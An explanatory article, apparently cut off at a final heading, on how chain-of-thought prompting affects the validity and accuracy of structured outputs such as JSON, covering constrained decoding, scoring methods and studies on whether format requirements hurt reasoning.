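# Chain-of-thought prompting and the quality of structured outputs from language models

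## What is chain-of-thought prompting, and what makes a structured output good?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a language model to write intermediate reasoning steps before its answer. Researchers at Google named it in 2022 and tried it on arithmetic problems, commonsense questions and small puzzles, where the answer is a number, a word or a letter. Structured output is text that another program has to read, such as a JSON record, a function call, a database query or a piece of code, so it must follow a formal syntax. JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a common format for passing data between programs, represents named fields and lists as plain text. Whether reasoning steps improve structured output depends partly on what counts as an improvement, since a record can have perfect syntax but contain the wrong price.

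### Writing one token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or short runs of characters from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 (2019) had about 50,000 tokens, and Qwen3 (2025) has about 152,000. Willard and Louf (2023) describe the basic generation loop in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*. The model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one, either at random in proportion to the probabilities or by taking the most probable (greedy decoding), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops at a special end token or at a length limit.

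Once a language model has generated a token, it can write a correction after it but cannot change it. Each token also becomes input for the tokens that follow. Chain-of-thought prompting relies on this, since a model that has written out a calculation can use it when generating the answer.

### Prompted reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a chain of thought as a series of intermediate steps, in natural language, that lead to the final output. An ordinary prompt with examples shows the model a few questions with their answers and then a new question. Wei and colleagues added a chain of thought between each example question and its answer. In their illustration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The ordinary example reads "The answer is 11", while the chain-of-thought version first notes that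 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then receives a new question about a cafeteria's apples and continues in the same pattern. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight on four of their five arithmetic benchmarks.

The position of the steps matters to the definition. Explanations usually come after an answer, by which point the answer already stands.

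In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the worked examples with the instruction "Let's think step by step". This method, called zero-shot CoT, takes two calls to the model. The first contains the question and the instruction, and the model writes its reasoning. The second contains the question, instruction and reasoning, plus a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes. A small program then takes the first thing in the completion that looks like an answer, so "probably 375 and 376" becomes 375. The second call is needed because the instruction doesn't set a place for the answer in the reasoning. Prompts with worked examples need only one call, because each example ends in the same fixed phrase and the model copies it.

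Writing reasoning before the answer is a nuisance when the answer is a single number, but it becomes a design problem when the answer is a structured output. For example, a shop's software might need an order for 3 boxes at 14.50 and 2 at 9.00, with 10% off, as JSON with item lines and a total. A chain of thought might be: 3 × 14.50 = 43.50; 2 × 9.00 = 18.00; together 61.50; 10% of that is 6.15; the total is 55.35. If the model writes those steps before the JSON, the software receives both, and a strict parser rejects the whole response.

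### Trained reasoning

Many newer models are trained to have a thinking mode, a reasoning phase that the model completes before its visible answer and that the software keeps separate from it. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the team built one. They first fine-tuned the model on long chains of thought and applied reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. They then fine-tuned it on a mixture of replies, some with reasoning between a pair of tags and others with nothing between the same tags. A flag in the user's message turns thinking on or off, and thinking is the default. A developer can also force a direct answer by inserting the empty pair of tags at the start of the reply, so that the model continues as if the reasoning were over. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that a single setting does this in the released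 models.

Commercial services work similarly. Anthropic's Claude models return their thinking in separate blocks before the response. OpenAI lets developers choose a level of reasoning effort. It charges for reasoning tokens as output but does not show them.

Prompted CoT comes from the wording of a request, whereas a thinking mode comes from training. Prompted CoT works on any model that will follow the request, and its steps appear in the reply. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* still distinguishes reasoning models such as o3, which the company trained to think longer, from GPT models such as GPT-4.1. That division no longer holds for all GPT models, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol don't allow reasoning to be turned off.

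On a model that always reasons, an experiment that compares "think step by step" with "reply in JSON only" has no condition without reasoning. The first prompt adds visible steps to the hidden reasoning, and the second leaves only the hidden reasoning. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tried to test 21 models with reasoning disabled, but for GPT-5, GPT-5-Mini and a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they had to use the lowest reasoning setting available.

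### Four ways to get an order wrong

A schema states formally which fields, types and nesting an output must have. For JSON the usual language is JSON Schema. One for the order could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "lines": {
      "type": "array",
      "items": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": {
          "quantity": {"type": "integer"},
          "unit_price": {"type": "number"}
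        },
        "required": ["quantity", "unit_price"],
        "additionalProperties": false
      }
    },
    "discount_percent": {"type": "number"},
    "total": {"type": "number"}
  },
  "required": ["lines", "discount_percent", "total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

All three top-level fields must be present, no others may appear, and the total must be a number. Schemas can be much stricter. A sample schema in dottxt's documentation page *Chain of Thought* limits a label to four values and each piece of quoted evidence to between 10 and 140 characters.

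The correct record is:

```json
{"lines": [{"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 14.50},
           {"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 9.00}],
 "discount_percent": 10, "total": 55.35}
```

The crudest fault is text that does not parse. Here the square bracket that should close the list is missing, and the shop's software cannot read any of it:

```text
{"lines": [{"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 14.50},
           {"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 9.00},
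 "discount_percent": 10, "total": 55.35}
```

An output can also parse and still break the schema. Quotation marks turn this total into a piece of text:

```json
{"lines": [{"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 14.50},
           {"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 9.00}],
 "discount_percent": 10, "total": "55.35"}
```

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) describes a receipt from which small models such as Qwen3-0.6B extracted the price as the string "4.98" instead of the number 4.98.

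The next record obeys the schema and contradicts itself. It lists a 10% discount and then gives the total without it:

```json
{"lines": [{"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 14.50},
           {"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 9.00}],
 "discount_percent": 10, "total": 61.50}
```

And a record can obey the schema, add up correctly, and describe an order that nobody placed. With the quantities swapped, the lines come to 56.00 and the discounted total to 50.40:

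```json
{"lines": [{"quantity": 2, "unit_price": 14.50},
           {"quantity": 3, "unit_price": 9.00}],
 "discount_percent": 10, "total": 50.40}
```

The missing bracket and the quoted total are failures of validity, meaning the output does not parse or does not follow its schema. The forgotten discount and the swapped quantities are failures of fit, meaning the output is valid but does not match the request. Chavan makes much the same distinction between structural and semantic correctness. One task in that study required two function calls, a web search and an email. Qwen3-0.6B produced only the search, but the output was still valid because the schema only required at least one call.

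### What constrained decoding guarantees

Software can rule out failures of validity while the model is writing. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of the loop, every token that would break a given grammar or schema. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, a study of the accuracy that models lose when a prompt requires a format, give the rule up to a scaling factor. Written out in full it is:

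$$p'(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ is legal}]}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[v \text{ is legal}]}$$

Here p is the model's own probability for the next token given the text so far, and the bracketed term is 1 for a legal token and 0 for any other. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the legal tokens' probabilities add up to 1.

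Suppose the model has reached the total in the shop's record and needs two tokens to write it. In this invented example, it first gives a probability of 0.50 to an opening quotation mark, 0.30 to `61` and 0.20 to `55`. The schema allows only a number, so masking sets the quotation mark's probability to zero. Dividing the other two by their sum, 0.50, gives 0.60 for `61` and 0.40 for `55`. Suppose the software draws `61`. For the second token, the model gives 0.80 to `.50` and 0.20 to the word `euros`, which is illegal inside a number, so `.50` rises to 1. The record now has a total of 61.50, which is a legal number but the wrong total. Masking left `61` and `55` in the same 3 to 2 ratio because both are legal and the schema has no rule about discounts.

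The set of legal tokens changes as the text grows. Willard and Louf illustrate this with a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five strings: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, only "A" is illegal. After ".2", the strings "." and ".2" are also illegal, since a number cannot have a second decimal point. Their method computes in advance which tokens are legal in each state of the pattern, so the software can look them up at each step instead of searching the vocabulary.

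This procedure guarantees that any finished output is valid, because each permitted token leaves the text as the beginning of some valid output, and the end token is permitted only when the output is complete. A length limit can still cut a record off in the middle. The guarantee also requires the software to handle everything in the schema, and Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) observe in *JSONSchemaBench* that each of these programs has limits in translating JSON schemas into constraints. They count a schema as truly covered only if the program permits every output that the schema permits and blocks all others. Since a schema can have infinitely many valid outputs, they test a weaker property, whether the outputs they see pass a validator.

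The guarantee does not cover fit. JSON Schema has no keyword for requiring one field to equal the sum of others minus the discount. Somebody could write the constant 55.35 into the schema, but they would have to calculate it first. Willard and Louf unintentionally illustrate the problem. They asked GPT-2 medium what year Noam Chomsky was born and allowed only years beginning with 19. The model produced 1952, which is in the right format but wrong, since Chomsky was born in 1928.

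Masking needs the model's probabilities at every step, so who can apply it depends on how a company releases the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as Qwen3, and run it with any masking program. Users can reach a closed model, such as GPT-6.2 or Claude, only through its provider's service, so they are limited to the constraints the provider offers. Lee and colleagues ran six open-weight models on their own installation and four closed models through the providers' services. Among the closed models, only OpenAI's accepted constraints for formats other than JSON.

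### How researchers score the result

Validity is easy to check. A parser catches a missing bracket, and a schema validator catches a total written as a quoted string when the schema requires a number. Chavan validated with jsonschema, a free Python library, as did Geng and colleagues.

Fit takes more work to check. For code and database queries, researchers usually run the program on tests, or run the query and compare the rows it returns with the expected ones. A common measure for code is pass@1, the share of programming problems that the first generated program solves. The nearest equivalent for the order is to recompute the total from the lines and the discount, which shows that 61.50 is wrong without any knowledge of what the customer wanted. This doesn't catch the swapped quantities, because the arithmetic is still consistent, so the researcher needs a reference answer to find them.

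Singh and colleagues run all of these checks except execution, in sequence. An output that fails to parse or violates the schema scores zero on content. Otherwise, they compute the share of reference values that the output matches exactly and in the same place, which they call Value Accuracy. The order has six values: two quantities, two prices, the discount and the total.

| Output | First check to catch it | Value Accuracy |
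|---|---|---|
| Correct record | None | 6/6 |
| Missing bracket | Parser | 0 |
| Total in quotation marks | Schema validator | 0 |
| Discount left out of total | Recomputing the total | 5/6 |
| Quantities swapped | Comparison with reference | 3/6 |
| Correct, but lines in reverse order | Comparison with reference | 2/6 |

The reversed record describes exactly what the customer ordered, but it scores lower than a record that would lead to the wrong goods being shipped. Singh and colleagues count position deliberately because it matters in a timeline or a list of speakers, but it does not matter here. Chavan's looser matching ignores case, spaces and some punctuation, so "TechCorp Inc." and "TechCorp Inc" count as equal. A rule that ignores full stops would also treat 55.35 and 5535 as equal if applied to prices.

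Chavan based half of the score for function calls on choosing the right functions and half on including the required parameters, regardless of their values. Llama-3.2-1B earned a full score under this rule on the search-and-email task, even though the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

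## Why would writing out steps first improve what follows?

Researchers explain the benefit of written steps in two ways. The computational explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation per token, and writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there. The informational explanation is that a chain of thought narrows the range of possible answers. The computational explanation has much stronger evidence, and the informational one needs some revision before it explains anything.

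### How much a model can compute per token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layers below. One layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another must happen in a higher layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can take before it produces a token.

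The total of the shop's order takes four such stages. The model can calculate 3 × 14.50 and 2 × 9.00 at the same time, but the sum, 61.50, needs both products, the discount of 6.15 needs the sum, and the total of 55.35 needs the discount. A model that writes the total directly must complete all four stages before it writes the first digits. The text already in the record helps only a little, because a layer can use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens but cannot send its own result back down the stack. Writing a result out returns it to the bottom of the stack, so once "61.50" is in the text, the model can use every layer to calculate the discount.

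Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that constant-depth circuits can solve with a reasonable number of AND, OR and NOT gates. With T written steps, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. One task, modular addition, is easy to do in parallel. On the other three, which included repeated squaring, models without written steps needed very many layers or failed altogether, while models with steps needed only a few layers.

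The length of the chain matters too. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows with the logarithm of the input's length adds little computational power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds meaningful power on sequential problems. These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, so they don't show how often a trained model runs into the limit.

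Models often get arithmetic wrong when they have to answer immediately. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, a post from December 2025, gives scores for answering random expressions with five to seven operations this way (the order total takes five). Gemini 3 Pro got 53.2% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 46.8%, compared with 16.2% for Qwen3-235B and 15.8% for GPT-4.1. On fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 went from 45% without reasoning to 91% with it. Stronger models can evidently do more without writing out steps, but they were still far from reliable. The kind of operation also matters. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with little or no reasoning were very good at addition but very poor at multiplication and division.

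### A test on five benchmarks

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers from three open-weight models on five benchmarks. GSM8K has school math word problems, MATH has competition math problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and ARC-Challenge has multiple-choice science questions. Kurtulush used 800 questions from each of these and all 164 problems in HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions.

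Kurtulush capped answers in the direct condition at 32 tokens, or 64 for MATH and 256 for HumanEval, to stop the models from writing out steps. The cap with chain of thought was 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with a chain, and the change in percentage points. Kurtulush calculated the change before rounding.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
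|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 (+68.0) | 13.8 → 73.6 (+59.9) | 39.9 → 93.8 (+53.9) |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 (+67.5) | 4.7 → 63.3 (+58.6) | 31.9 → 87.3 (+55.4) |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 (+4.6) | 68.8 → 71.3 (+2.5) | 82.0 → 84.4 (+2.4) |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 (0.0) | 82.2 → 85.5 (+3.3) | 94.5 → 95.2 (+0.8) |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 (−28.7) | 51.8 → 61.0 (+9.1) | 62.2 → 85.4 (+23.2) |

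The computational explanation fits the gains of 54 to 68 points on mathematics and almost none on knowledge questions. But these benchmarks differ in many ways besides the number of steps, so a comparison within a single benchmark is more convincing. Kurtulush sorted the MATH problems by a rough count of their equations. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, its accuracy fell from 45.5% on the problems with the fewest equations to 15.4% on those with seven or more. With a chain of thought, its accuracy stayed between 82% and 89%.

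Memorised answers don't explain the gap either. When Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in the same problems, the gains were still 60 to 65 points.

The study has two weaknesses. The chain-of-thought condition gave the models both more computation and a place to write results, and Kurtulush acknowledges that the design cannot separate their effects. The models also scored 82% to 95% on ARC-Challenge without writing out steps, perhaps partly because the questions were in their training data, so there was little room to improve.

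Kurtulush had also predicted, in a plan registered before most of the data came in, that writing out steps would lower scores on the knowledge questions, but it didn't. An early draft reported a large drop because the scoring program took the first standalone letter from A to D as the model's answer. If a response discussed option A before choosing C, the program recorded A.

### The 256-token cap on code

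The HumanEval row is harder to interpret. Under the direct prompt, Qwen2.5-32B scored 62.2%, well below the 74.4% of its much smaller sibling, which suggests that the test measured more than programming ability. The output cap is a likely cause, since a Python function cut off partway fails every test, and a model that adds comments or an introduction reaches the cap sooner.

Kurtulush argues that the cap cannot be responsible, because it was the same for both Qwen models and their results moved in opposite directions. This follows only if the two models wrote direct answers of similar length. If the 32B model's answers were longer, part of its 23.2-point gain comes from having room to finish.

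Truncation is a less likely reason for the 7B model's fall to 45.7%, since it had 2,048 tokens in that run. Kurtulush calls the result genuine but unexplained. The scoring could have contributed, because the scoring program ran the longest block of Python in each response, which isn't always the finished function when the response is full of reasoning. Kurtulush had earlier fixed a scoring error in which leftover chat markers made correct programs crash, putting the 32B model's direct score at 15.9%.

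*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Qwen's developers, also gives far higher scores than Kurtulush found in either condition, at 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 72.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's 9.1-point gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The HumanEval results are therefore weak evidence for or against the idea that reasoning helps.

### Chains of thought as information

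Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation*, set out the informational explanation as background to a set of coding experiments. Let X be the request, C the chain of thought and Y the output. If the model always writes a chain first, the probability of an output is an average over all the chains it might write:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{C} P(C \mid X)\, P(Y \mid X, C)$$

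Jin and colleagues leave out the sum and treat the product for a single chain as an approximation. They then measure the value of the chain by how much it reduces uncertainty about the output:

$$I(Y; C \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For options with probabilities p, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The difference, I, is the conditional mutual information.

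Suppose a manager asks for sales by customer in March, and two database queries are equally likely, one filtering by order date and the other by payment date. Two equal options have an entropy of exactly 1 bit. The model then writes in its chain that, according to the table description in the prompt, a sale counts when the customer pays. The probabilities become 90% for payment date and 10% for order date. The entropy is now

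$$-0.9 \log_2 0.9 - 0.1 \log_2 0.1 \approx 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469$$

so this chain has removed about 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

Jin and colleagues add that irrelevant or invented reasoning may increase uncertainty, and that this would explain why chains of thought sometimes fail. A single chain can increase uncertainty, but the formula averages over all chains, and that average cannot rise because mutual information is never negative, as *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) also points out. Suppose the model is 90% sure of a query before reasoning. Four chains in five make it certain, and the fifth leaves it at 50/50. The fifth chain raises the entropy from 0.47 bits to 1, but the average over all chains falls to 0.2.

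A more serious problem is that the formula, applied to a model's own probabilities, measures how certain the model is of an output, not whether the output is correct. In the sales example, half the chains might move the model to 90% for payment date and the other half to 90% for order date. Each chain removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits, but the model still picks the correct query only half the time.

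If Y instead stands for the correct output, a chain that the model derives from the prompt alone adds no information about Y. The model produces the chain from the prompt, its fixed weights and some random draws, and processing these cannot add information about the correct output that wasn't already available. In the shop's order, there isn't even any uncertainty to remove, because the prompt fully determines the total, and a reader with unlimited computing power would see at once that it is 55.35.

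The informational explanation can be repaired by accounting for real models' limited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines information relative to what a particular reader can extract. An encrypted message contains all the information in its text in the ordinary sense, but it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it, so decryption creates usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about features calculated from a dataset. By this definition, "61.50" is useful in the chain because the model can get to 55.35 more easily from it than from the prompt. The repaired explanation therefore restates the computational one.

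In most of Jin and colleagues' conditions, GPT-5-Mini or DeepSeek-R1 wrote the chains, and models as small as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then wrote the code. A stronger model's chain can contain knowledge that the smaller model lacks, so gains from such chains don't show what a model can achieve with its own reasoning.

### Where the harm comes from

On the informational explanation, a bad chain of thought can only do damage if the model relies on it too much, because an ideal reader could ignore it. For example, if the model miscalculates 3 × 14.50 as 45.50 and does everything else correctly, it gets a sum of 63.50 and a total of 57.15. A model that follows its chain more closely is more likely to end up with this wrong total.

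Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, checked every fact in the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash produced on simple factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 such questions, the model answered correctly 41.4% of the time when its reasoning contained only true facts and 26.4% of the time when it contained at least one false fact. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared different chains of reasoning for the same question.

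Uncertainty about the answer gives some warning that a solution is wrong. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, used Qwen3-8B to measure the entropy of the answer after each step of solutions that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote for MATH problems. The entropy fell steadily along correct solutions. Along wrong ones it was often flat or rising, although on easier topics it fell there too. Guo also measured confidence by the probability of the answer itself, but this did not separate correct solutions from wrong ones and was often higher for the wrong ones.

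Apart from any misplaced trust in them, written steps seem to lower accuracy by adding distance between a prompt's examples and the answer. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models a few examples of inputs and outputs and asked them to apply the same rule to a new input. Direct answers beat chain of thought by an average of 5.1 points over nine datasets. They then had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. These texts contained no reasoning that could mislead the models, but accuracy still generally fell as the texts got longer. Placing the reasoning before the examples recovered some of the loss. The effect of distance could be a concern for structured output, since prompts often include a few sample records for the model to imitate.

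### Which outputs should benefit

If the computational explanation is right, the benefit depends on the field. In the shop's order, the model copies the quantities, prices and discount from the request, so a chain of thought should help little with those fields. It should help a lot with the total, which depends on several linked steps. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer missing brackets, since the next bracket depends mainly on those already in the text. Written steps should therefore improve fit much more than validity.

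The broadest evidence for this division by task predates Kurtulush's study. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons between chain of thought and direct answers from 110 papers. Chain of thought improved results by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.1% with direct answers and 56.8% with chain of thought. Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets gave similar results. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the total gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

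They also separated planning from execution. Models first turned a word problem into a Python program, then either stated the answer directly, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Working through the program step by step helped much more than just having it, which did not account for most of the gain. Using the interpreter usually worked better still. For the shop, this suggests having the model extract the lines and the discount, and having ordinary software calculate the total.

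Kurtulush's results also show the decline with depth within a single benchmark. Other later work shows that reasoning can help models recall knowledge. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not reliably recall when asked directly. The reasoning included both trained thinking modes and prompted CoT, which they used for GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3.

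Writing out text before answering can improve recall even when the text contains no useful steps. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%. Real reasoning did better when they allowed many attempts per question, partly because related facts in the chain helped the model find the right one. Telling a model to reason adds little if it already does so. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that "think step-by-step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by just over 1 point on two sets of factual questions.

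These findings are compatible with Kurtulush's near-zero effects because MMLU and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer. Calderon and colleagues found that models could often recognise facts they failed to produce unaided. In a structured output, a field with a fixed list of permitted values resembles a multiple-choice question, so reasoning may improve it less than it improves an open field that the model has to fill from memory.

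The benefit is less clear for code and database queries. When a model writes a query to add up an order, the database does the arithmetic, so the model doesn't handle execution, the part that gained most from written steps in Sprague and colleagues' tests. The model still has to work out which tables, conditions and operations the request requires. Reasoning should help when one of those choices depends on another, and much less when the query follows almost word for word from the request.

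## Does requiring a format make a model reason worse?

When a prompt requires JSON, the model has to solve the task and follow the syntax in the same output. The requirement can interfere with written reasoning steps, for example by shortening them or moving them after the answer. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much this reduces accuracy, partly because they have run different comparisons. Some compared free-text output with output from prompts that request a format. Others kept the request the same and compared output with and without constrained decoding.

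### JSON mode and the order of the fields

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B. Three of their tasks required reasoning: the math word problems of GSM8K, Last Letter Concatenation (joining the last letters of four names) and Shuffled Objects (tracking who holds what after a series of swaps). Four classification tasks required choosing a label, such as one of 49 diseases for a patient's profile.

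They tried four degrees of restriction. In the loosest, the model answered in free text. The second was two-pass generation, in which a second call converted the free-text answer into the required format. In the third, the prompt specified JSON, XML or YAML with one field for reasoning and one for the answer. (XML marks fields with tags, and YAML mostly with line breaks and indentation.) The strictest was JSON mode, a provider setting meant to ensure valid JSON but not any particular schema.

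Two-pass generation scored about the same as free text. On GSM8K, requesting JSON lowered the scores of four of the five models by 2 to 63 points. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest loss, from 86.5% to 23.4%, largely because 60% of its JSON replies did not parse. It scored 87.0% when the prompt requested JSON without specifying the fields. Parsing failures can't explain every loss, because Llama-3-8B fell from 70.1% to 28.0% on Last Letter Concatenation even though almost all of its JSON parsed.

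In JSON mode, scores on Last Letter Concatenation collapsed to 1.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.7% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 7.6% for Llama-3-8B. When Tam and colleagues looked at GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies, they found that every one put the answer before the reasoning, as in this invented record:

```json
{"answer": "axrh",
 "reason": "Anna ends in a, Felix in x, Omar in r and Ruth in h."}
```

JSON mode had therefore turned a chain of thought into a direct answer.

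Tam and colleagues concluded that stricter formats generally harm reasoning more, but one of their results suggests the opposite. OpenAI had just released a stricter feature that holds the output to a full schema. GPT-4o-mini scored 86.1% on Last Letter Concatenation with this feature, compared with 76.0% in JSON mode and 83.1% in free text. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7% with the feature, about 3 points below free text.

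Requiring a format often helped with classification. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right disease 41.6% of the time in free text, 60.3% when the prompt requested JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode narrowed the possible answers, while free text introduced distractions. Requesting JSON in the prompt did not always help, however. On a task about identifying stereotypes, Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% in free text, 39.5% with requested JSON and 74.6% in JSON mode.

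### Asking for JSON and enforcing it

Will Kurt disputed these results in *Say What You Mean*, a post that the company .txt published in November 2024. The company has a commercial interest in the question. According to AI Engineer's *Making model outputs dependable with structured generation*, its chief executive, Rémi Louf, co-maintains Outlines, the constrained-decoding library that Kurt used. He also wrote a paper on the method with Willard.

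Kurt mainly objected to the prompts. For JSON mode, Tam and colleagues had told Llama-3-8B to use "the tool" without explaining what the tool was, asking for JSON, or listing the fields to include. Kurt wrote a new prompt that described the two fields and included a worked example in the right format. With constrained decoding, Llama-3-8B then scored 78% on GSM8K, 77% on Last Letter Concatenation and 44% on Shuffled Objects. Kurt gives its scores for unstructured output as 77%, 73% and 41%.

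For Last Letter Concatenation, though, the 73% comes from a run where the prompt requested JSON but nothing enforced it. Free text scored 66%. The 4-point gain from enforcement is about 6 of the 150 questions, so it could easily be chance. The larger gap between free text and JSON can't be attributed to the format alone either, because the JSON prompt was rewritten and the free-text prompt was close to the original. Kurt showed convincingly that bad prompts caused much of the collapse in JSON mode, but not that JSON improves reasoning.

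Independent reruns had mixed results. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (dylancastillo.co) reports that structured output lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores on some tasks, while the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash were less clear.

### Free text against a requested format

The JSON in these tests had a single field for all the reasoning. A more elaborate structure might guide the model better. Gunasekara and Ratnayake tested this idea on Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large in *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (2025). They adapted Self-Discover, a 2024 prompting method in which the model chooses from a list of general reasoning strategies, adjusts them to the task, and writes a plan as a JSON object whose fields it then fills in. In their version, the models wrote a separate plan for each problem, in either JSON or ordinary prose, and then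 followed it. The JSON plans put the reasoning before the final answer.

Prose plans did better than JSON plans throughout. On 200 problems from the MATH benchmark, Llama scored 63.5% with JSON plans and 75.5% with prose plans, while Mistral scored 67.5% with JSON and 76.5% with prose. The difference was only about 2 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, and about 6 points on T4D, which tests reasoning about what people know and need.

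The prompts for the two kinds of plan were worded differently, which may account for part of the gap. The quality of a plan can also matter more than its format. Llama scored 100% on T4D with the original method, which used one JSON plan for the whole task, based on ten sample questions. The best result with a prose plan for each problem was 86.4%. Gunasekara and Ratnayake therefore provide good evidence that JSON can interfere with working through a math problem, even in very large models, but they don't show that prose is always the better format for a plan.

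Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the other instructions. They gave GPT-4o eight sets of reasoning questions on subjects including math, credit decisions and whether a program will compile. The format was free text, JSON, XML or YAML, always with the same two parts, reasoning and answer. They also varied the persona, telling the model to act as an ordinary expert such as a math teacher, or as a chef, detective, judge or artist.

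The researchers varied the format and the persona independently, so they could attribute a consistent difference between formats on the same questions to the format itself. They took the questions that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right when the format changed, tested whether one direction was significantly more common, and combined the results across personas. They tested the persona's effect similarly, then classified each case by whether the format, the persona, both or neither had a significant effect.

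They found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. These scenarios are 24 combinations of dataset and format, each judged at two significance thresholds, 0.05 and 0.1. The five exceptions come from three combinations. YAML raised the score on Last Letter Concatenation from 94.0% to 97.7%, JSON lowered the score on Shuffled Objects from 99.2% to 96.5%, and YAML lowered the score on compiling code from 83.1% to 79.1%. Even if format had no effect, 24 tests at the 0.1 threshold would produce two or three exceptions on average.

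"No causal effect" is too strong a conclusion to draw from the lack of a significant difference. One dataset had only 40 questions, and the score there rose from 25% to 33% with JSON, but the increase was not significant. On three others, GPT-4o scored at least 94% in free text, so those questions may have been too easy to show any harm from requiring a format.

Its successor, GPT-4.1, did worse on Shuffled Objects, falling from 98.5% in free text to 85.9% with JSON. Yuan and colleagues found no significant effect for the reasoning model o3 on the three datasets they gave it. On Shuffled Objects, it scored 98.8% in free text and 100% in every structured format. This may be because o3 works out the answer in its trained reasoning phase, before it writes any JSON. The evidence is limited, though, because o3 had almost no room to improve on one of the three datasets.

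### The format tax in ten models

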